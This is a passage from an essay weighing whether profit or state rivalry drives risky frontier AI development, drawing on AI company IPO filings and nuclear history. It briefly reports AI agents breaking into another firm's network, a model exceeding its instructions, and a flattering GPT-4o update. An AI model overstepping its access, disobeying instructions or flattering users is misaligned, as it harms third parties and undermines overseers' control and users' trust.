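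Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes what Amodei wrote about commercial incentives but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares. A slowdown agreed among all the leading developers could be good for business, because it would protect their positions and reduce spending on the next model. Competition law normally forbids rivals to make such agreements, so the second step of Amodei's plan would need an exemption. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes the quick support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their support is consistent with sharing Amodei's fears, but also with liking the idea of a legal truce.

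Amodei's record supports his sincerity. He was working on the risks of AI by 2016, as he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), years before Anthropic existed. But a sincere person can still run a company that will not slow down before its rivals do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the public version of the company's share registration document that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. In the same document, Anthropic presents AI that improves itself as central to its business and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it.

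### Which rivals did they mention?

When OpenAI explained its August pauses and the release of Astra, it mentioned neither its American competitors nor China. This omission is weak evidence about motive, since a company has little to gain by mentioning rivals in a statement about safety. Internal messages are more informative. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 impressed users, Altman declared a "code red". According to memos described in Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, he had staff put aside advertising, shopping tools and health agents to improve ChatGPT. Google had also alarmed him ten years earlier, when he emailed Musk.

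Amodei's essay is the exception. He argues that refusing to build AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* stresses his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also repeats his call for chip controls. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

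So executives mention China mainly when they discuss what governments should do, and American competitors when they decide what their own staff should do. This is evidence against the idea that fear of China drives the companies' day-to-day choices. The pauses are a weaker test of that idea because they lasted days or weeks, and a developer that believes it is several months ahead of China can stop for two weeks without losing its lead.

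### Do the share offerings explain the restraint?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised about $81 billion from the public and another $26 billion from companies that included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenAI may follow in 2027. The sale does not easily explain Anthropic's earlier decisions, even if the September essay looks like advertising for it. The company was already preparing to sell shares both when it abandoned its pledge in February, a less careful choice, and when it paused training environments in August, a more careful one.

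One answer is that investors dislike scandals more than they value promises. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the filing's warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic's business. By August, lawmakers were already responding with a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Anthropic also told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, which gives it another reason to be careful. These risks may explain why a company would promise less in February, before anything had gone wrong, but stop work in August after its agents broke into someone's network.

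Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Companies selling shares commonly list a great many, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. One reason is that shareholders can sue over dangers a company knew about and left out. The section's length therefore doesn't show that Anthropic was unusually honest, though few such filings mention human extinction, as this one does.

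*We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post supporting a petition for a slower pace, argues that competition and the need to pay off debts drive the two leading companies. Anthropic's figures partly support this. According to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), the company has committed to spend about $895 billion on computing, with about $70 billion due within a year. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports that its revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October. If the commitments were spread evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, which is more than that revenue. Anthropic also has to pay for many of the contracts whether or not it uses the computers, so a pause in training would save little.

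Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash in June, before it raised another $107 billion, so it could slow down for many months without failing. The pressure not to slow down comes from the growth it chose to promise for later years.

New shareholders will find it hard to push Anthropic toward either more profit or more caution. Mowshowitz explains that a single special share gives the founders together 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. The market therefore cannot simply replace them, though a strict version of the profit explanation requires that it could. Investors who would prefer more caution cannot do much either. Index funds own a little of almost everything and would suffer from a general disaster, and *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) cites an estimate that they will buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the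 year. The companies that bought shares privately sell chips or computing power, and they profit when Anthropic uses more of these.

The founders' interests are mixed. They sold about 23 million shares, worth some $1.9 billion at the offer price, and kept stakes worth nearly $150 billion. They have also pledged to give 80 per cent of their shares to charity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Someone who plans to give away most of a fortune has less reason to take risks for personal luxury, but may still want the gift to be as large as possible.

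As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors might value the shares less for that reason. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make the company's systems safe and not to give in to business pressure. That promise is hard to reconcile with a filing that describes pacing as something the whole industry must do together.

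### What would count against the profit explanation?

Profit can explain any decision an AI company makes if releases are attributed to revenue and delays to concern about reputation, lawsuits or regulation. Testing that explanation requires identifying decisions it would rule out. The table compares a company that cares only about profit with one that also cares about harm to strangers.

| Situation | Only profit matters | Harm to strangers also matters | What happened |
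|---|---|---|---|
| The company's agents break into another firm | Pause, to limit lawsuits and new laws | Pause | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks |
| Private tests reveal a dangerous ability | Stay quiet unless the secret is likely to get out | Disclose it and delay the model | OpenAI disclosed it within a day and started the release four weeks later |
| A new model exceeds its instructions | Hold it back, because customers would object | Hold it back | OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
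| Users enjoy a harmful habit | Release | Look for the harm first | OpenAI released the GPT-4o update and withdrew it after an outcry |
| A year's slowdown would let rivals overtake | Refuse | Slow down only if that would reduce the total risk | No leading developer has slowed down for a year alone |

The break-in and the disobedient model can't show which of the two motives was behind the companies' decisions, although people cite these cases most often as proof of restraint. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet.

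OpenAI's early warning about Astra is the best evidence against the view that profit alone explains the companies' decisions. Nobody outside OpenAI knew the test results, and the company announced them before it had finished its assessment. But OpenAI had publicly promised to act on such results, and California's 2025 law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI may therefore have disclosed the results in August as much because of an earlier commitment that had become legally binding as out of goodwill.

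The GPT-4o update fits the profit explanation best, but OpenAI could reverse that kind of harm in days. The companies' behaviour on a long slowdown again fits both motives. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. No leading developer has tried to provide that time alone, either because it would lose money or because it expects its rivals to keep developing AI in the meantime. Competition between companies prevents the slowdown in both cases, but the company's own desire for profit is to blame only in the first.

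Readers can also check whether an executive held a view before it became useful to the company. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could hardly keep control of AI that improves itself without limits. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports Wang as saying that Mark Zuckerberg has called on all the laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving customers instead of on research into self-improving AI. Meta would gain if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed, because it trails both. But *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote in March 2025, before he joined Meta, had already treated automated AI research as the most dangerous step. His other claim, that Meta delayed its Muse model for months over safety, is harder to believe without knowing what the tests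 found or whether the model was otherwise ready.

Better evidence may come from Anthropic's new obligations as a listed company. It has to publish quarterly results and tell shareholders about events that matter to its business. If it ever stops training for several months while its rivals continue, outsiders will be able to estimate what that cost.

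## Would the danger remain without the profit motive?

Even a complete record of what the AI companies gained and lost by their decisions would not show what a government would have decided in their place. In a 2024 article for Jacobin, Garrison Lovely blamed capitalism for making AI more dangerous. A reader objected that the Soviet Union was not capitalist and still built nuclear and biological weapons, no more safely than capitalist countries did. The reader added that the Chinese state also wants rapid progress in AI, for security, control and economic growth.

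Lovely answered that he had described the industry as it is, without claiming much about how AI would develop under another system. He pointed out that the leading laboratories are all corporations. A corporation can raise its profits enormously by replacing workers with AI, while a government has to weigh the gains against the risk of unrest and lost support. He also expected governments to be more willing than companies to pay to reduce a risk that everyone shares.

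Lovely's answer is sound but limited. The Soviet record shows that people can be reckless without seeking profit, but that doesn't rule out profit making OpenAI or Anthropic reckless. But his answer also gives up the boldest version of the profit explanation, that the danger comes from profit and would disappear without it.

People who call profit the root cause may mean that the danger would not exist without it, that profit would produce the danger by itself even if no state feared another, or that removing profit would reduce the danger more than removing anything else. Rivalry between states can be a root cause in the same three ways.

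### Accidents without shareholders

The Soviet Union made plutonium for its first bombs at Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that opened in 1948. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, built it in great haste and secrecy. According to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*, workers' radiation doses averaged about 200 milligrays or more a year until 1953, at least 40 times the average in recent decades. The plant also discharged radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream used for water. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* reports that nearly all of the radioactivity entered the river in the two years from December 1949, just after the first Soviet bomb test.

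In September 1957, a tank of liquid waste at Mayak exploded after its cooling failed. The contamination reached about 300 kilometres to the north-east, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*. The authorities evacuated the worst-hit settlements within 10 days but took up to 250 days to move people from others, and they told the public nothing. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the accident in a British magazine in 1976, but Soviet officials confirmed it only in 1989.

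The United States also made plutonium with almost no profit motive. DuPont built the Hanford plant in Washington State and ran it during the Second World War. It accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs because critics had accused it of profiteering from the First World War. In December 1949, after another contractor had taken over, operators at Hanford released radioactive iodine into the air to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants. People living nearby learned of it in 1986.

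American scientists made a different kind of mistake with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested in the Pacific in March 1954. Ord (2022) explains in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that they expected it to release as much energy as 5 million tonnes of TNT. They assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone, and one of the boat's crew died. Secrecy kept the crew from knowing what they were near, though it did not cause the lithium error. Haste may have made the fallout worse, since the commanders went ahead after the wind forecast worsened.

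In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet germ-weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without knowing it was missing. His account is second-hand, but the secrecy is better documented. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took away hospital records. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

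The Chernobyl disaster happened at a civilian power station in April 1986. The reactor's control rods had graphite tips, so under some conditions inserting them to shut it down briefly increased its power. Engineers at another Soviet plant had measured this effect in 1983, but nobody properly warned the Chernobyl operators. Before the accident, the operators were about to begin a safety test when the regional grid controller asked them to keep generating for the evening peak. The test began about ten hours late, with a night shift that had not prepared for it. Soviet planners had also saved money by building the reactor without a full containment structure.

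So this kind of recklessness requires neither profit nor rivalry between states. Rivalry explains the hurry at Mayak but does little to explain Chernobyl, where managers had output targets and budgets instead of shareholders. Neither the targets nor the budgets included the harm an accident would do to people living around the plant, so that harm was an externality even though nobody was making a profit. Lovely's hope that governments will take such harms into account therefore depends on whether the people at risk can find out about them and object.

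A list of state accidents can't show that states are more dangerous than companies, because anyone could make a similar list for companies. For example, Tokyo Electric Power, the private owner of the Fukushima reactors, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could be more than 15 metres high at the site, but put off building defences. A fairer comparison would follow similar plants under one regulator as some came under stronger pressure to make money.

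### Reactors that changed owners

Changes in American electricity markets made that comparison possible by accident. Until the late 1990s, utilities generally charged customers their costs plus a regulated return. Several states then opened generation to competition, and utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices and kept any savings. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

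*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety had, if anything, improved at reactors that moved to the new companies. Hausman compared the change at these reactors with the change at the others over the same years, so that any nationwide trend would affect both groups. This comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. In support of that assumption, she found no significant difference in their safety records before the transfers, and no sign that states had deregulated because of poor nuclear safety.

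An earlier version of the study, Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, covers 103 reactors and gives these results:

| Measure | Change after the transfer | Change for the same output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% | −42% |
| Total radiation dose to workers | −25% | A larger fall, but imprecise |
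| Average dose per worker | −18% | A larger fall, but imprecise |

The right-hand column matters because the transferred reactors ran for more of the year and so had more chances to go wrong. The figures in the middle column are imprecise. Those for shutdowns and enforcement actions are compatible with no change, though they rule out an increase of more than about 6 per cent. Hausman chose measures that are hard to hide. For example, a plant cannot conceal a sudden loss of power because the grid meters its output.

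Her explanation is that a shutdown costs a market-driven owner a great deal. She cites operating costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for fossil-fuel plants. If the fossil-fuel plants set the price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns 1.88 cents on each of the 24 million kilowatt-hours it produces daily, or about $450,000. An owner who neglects maintenance risks losing that amount every day the reactor is down. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of replacement electricity on to its customers.

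Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in method and data. They found a much smaller effect, which was not significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The improvement is therefore doubtful, but they did not find that safety had got worse.

The study also can't measure the risk of a catastrophe. If about 50 transferred reactors ran for ten years without a meltdown, we can rule out with 95 per cent confidence only a meltdown rate above about 3 in 500 reactor-years, or 0.6 per cent a year. The American regulator's goal is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, so the risk could have risen fifty-fold from that level without anyone noticing.

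Hausman compared owners who kept the gains from running a plant well with owners who had to share them with customers. This was not a comparison of profit with its absence, since most of the utilities that kept their reactors had shareholders too. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) warns that the result relies on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. American nuclear regulation was strict by then. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, dates the surge in new requirements to around 1970. The result may not apply abroad. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied reliability rather than safety and found that market reforms brought large gains in the United States and Canada but little or nothing elsewhere.

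Profit alone therefore does not make a dangerous industry less safe, at least where minor failures stop production and a regulator can prolong the stoppage. AI developers face much less of that pressure. For example, ChatGPT stayed on sale after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Developers would have a stronger commercial reason to prevent serious near misses if a regulator could suspend sales of a model after one.

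### Selling reactors in the 1970s

Profit and state interest can also work together. In the 1970s American companies dominated the market for nuclear reactors, and their French and West German competitors needed foreign orders. They could win buyers by offering two kinds of plant that the United States would not sell: enrichment plants for uranium and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

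The manufacturers wanted the revenue, but their governments also wanted jobs, export earnings and influence, and West Germany hoped for Brazilian uranium. Each supplier could argue that if it refused, another would make the sale and the technology would spread anyway.

India showed the danger of nuclear exports in May 1974, when it tested a bomb made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The guidelines they published in 1978 required safeguards on listed exports and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. A supplier that refused a sale now had less reason to fear that a competitor would take the order, and all of them could still sell reactors.

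The group had mixed success. South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant under American pressure in 1976, before the guidelines existed, and France stopped work on Pakistan's plant in 1978. West Germany promised to export no more reprocessing plants but kept its agreement with Brazil. Pakistan turned to centrifuges and bought many of the parts from European companies, because export rules covered complete plants better than components.

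The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) that strategic interests predicted which states had helped others with sensitive nuclear technology, while economic motives did not. China helped Pakistan, for example, because both saw India as an enemy. His finding is a good reason not to blame the spread of nuclear weapons mainly on the profit motive. It fits the Brazilian deal less well, since West Germany and Brazil had no common enemy nearby.

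AI suppliers could also compete by offering what a more careful supplier refuses to sell, such as a model with weaker safeguards. Each supplier would lose less from a common limit on such products than from a limit on AI as a whole. Governments would probably have to agree on the limit, as they did in London, because competition law might prevent suppliers from agreeing on it themselves.

### Which cause is the better target?

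Rivalry between states, like profit, is not sufficient to cause reckless development, because the superpowers limited their weapons while they were still rivals. Either could still be the best one to target, depending on how the two combine. The table illustrates this with made-up probabilities of disaster in two hypothetical worlds.

| Which pressures remain | Either pressure can sustain a race | A race needs both |
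|---|---|---|
| Profit and state rivalry | 10% | 10% |
| State rivalry only | 9% | 2% |
| Profit only | 9% | 2% |
| Neither | 1% | 1% |

If either profit or rivalry can sustain a race on its own, removing just one lowers the risk by one percentage point, while removing both lowers it by nine. Someone who removed only one would wrongly conclude that it had never mattered much. If a race needs both pressures, removing either one lowers the risk nearly as much as removing both, so it makes sense to remove whichever is easier.

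AI seems closer to the case in which competition among either companies or states is enough to drive a race. OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google to advanced AI before the US government took much interest, and Mayak shows that states can sustain a race without companies. But a state will only race for a technology it wants, and China does not appear to have bet on superintelligence. Removing profit today might therefore slow the race considerably until a government decided to take the companies' place.

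### Changing who owns the company or who pays

Nonprofit control removes shareholders' claim to unlimited returns, but developers still need money, which is why OpenAI's original structure did not last. They still have ambitions and fear rivals. Nonprofit control also tempts people who believe they would use AI more responsibly than anyone else to build it first, and if they are wrong, no owners can replace the nonprofit's board.

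Lovely is less attached to state control than his critics might expect. In the Clearer Thinking interview *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024), he says that markets are good at exchange and at setting prices, and that changing everything at once often goes badly. Among other reforms, he favours putting employees on company boards, as Germany does. AI researchers often see a danger before anyone else, so giving them board votes could help. But many own shares in their employers, so their interests are closer to investors' than a German car worker's are.

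Liability leaves the profit motive in place but makes a company pay for the harm it does, up to the amount it owns. A tax could cover the rest, because the government would collect it before the model's release. In the earlier example, early release would earn the company $10 billion and cost it an expected $5 billion, while society's expected loss would be $100 billion. A tax of $95 billion would cover the gap between the two losses, and the company would hold the model back. But if officials mistakenly put the chance of disaster at 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, they would set the tax at about $1 billion, and the company would go ahead.

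The company usually knows more about the danger than officials do, and a tax based on the danger gives it a reason not to investigate closely. Liability creates a similar problem, because an employee's written warning can become evidence in court. Liability also gives a company a reason to move its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. Neither remedy restrains a competitor in a country that does not adopt it.

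### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI at least as capable as people in every field. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Ord puts the cost of the whole American bomb programme at about $1.8 billion, or 0.75 per cent of one year's national output.

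A national project would remove the need to please investors if the government ran it rather than paying companies to. It would also merge domestic competitors. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, when each team knows only its own ability, going from five teams to two lowers the risk of disaster from 44 to 33 per cent, even if enmity between the teams doubles from 0.5 to 1. This is the best safety argument for nationalisation. But the model leaves out war, and a foreign government might see a national AI project as preparation for war.

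Rivalry between states would remain and probably get worse. The American bomb programme began from fear of a German one, but *Are you really in a race?* points out that Germany had decided against a project on that scale in 1942. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, in 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious programme. Hardly anyone followed him, and work continued after Germany surrendered. By then the government had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan and the money it had already spent. Ord describes a meeting at which James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, said that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. A government can therefore feel pressure to show a return on an investment even though it has no shareholders.

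Secrecy would be the other new source of danger. In 1942 Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might, in theory, ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer's group calculated that it could not happen. Ord gives them credit for checking, but objects that no outsider reviewed the work and that the people doing it wanted the bomb to go ahead. He compares their calculation with the one for Castle Bravo, in which scientists with more time and knowledge still made a serious error. A separate team could have repeated the calculation without breaking secrecy, and another could have argued against proceeding. A secret AI project could use both methods.

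The Manhattan Project's secrecy also kept useful people out of decisions. President Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee, and the head of the scientific effort told the scientists not to discuss it. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had seen the full surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. Byrnes opposed the petition, and it never reached Truman. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies.

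But the secrecy did not work. By one Soviet estimate, spies passed on about 10,000 typed pages, and Ord cites estimates that this saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Some attempts at secrecy even revealed information. In 1940, Soviet scientists noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. After the war, the American government removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the second edition of its official report, and Soviet readers who compared the editions realized that the problem was important. A national AI project could therefore lose the benefit of outside criticism and still fail to keep its methods from a determined rival.

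Ord warns against treating the history of the atomic bomb as a guide to AI. The Manhattan Project took place during a world war, and a peacetime project could have congressional oversight and independent safety staff. But its supporters would justify the cost by arguing that beating China is urgent, and officials who believe this will be tempted to see oversight as delay.

### A CERN for AI

The particle physics laboratory CERN began in 1954 with 12 member states. Its founding agreement excludes military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. An AI laboratory on that model would not need to sell products, and its members would not compete with each other. Its staff could also let outsiders check for the kind of danger that Oppenheimer's group had to assess in private. Before CERN started its largest particle collider in 2008, some people feared it might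 create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN physicists published their reasons for thinking the collider was safe, and a committee of outside scientists reviewed them.

CERN can be open because its discoveries have little immediate military or commercial value. A fully open AI laboratory would give its most dangerous models to anyone who wanted them, so a closed one would be more like the Atomic Development Authority that the United States proposed in 1946 than like CERN. Hatz notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea of international control, while accepting how much sovereignty states would have to give up.

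The remaining rivalry would depend on who joined. A laboratory of American allies would still be racing China, and China might regard it as a larger Manhattan Project. If China joined, the two governments could supervise the work together, but each would have a new reason to cheat, because its scientists could use what they learned at the joint laboratory in a secret project at home. With no competitor, the laboratory could work slowly and carefully, but to keep it going, its managers would still need impressive results to persuade governments to pay for the next, larger machine.

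Urenco, a European nuclear company, shows how hard it is to share a dangerous technology safely. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set it up in the early 1970s to enrich uranium together, under a treaty that barred it from producing material for weapons. In 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to build its bomb.
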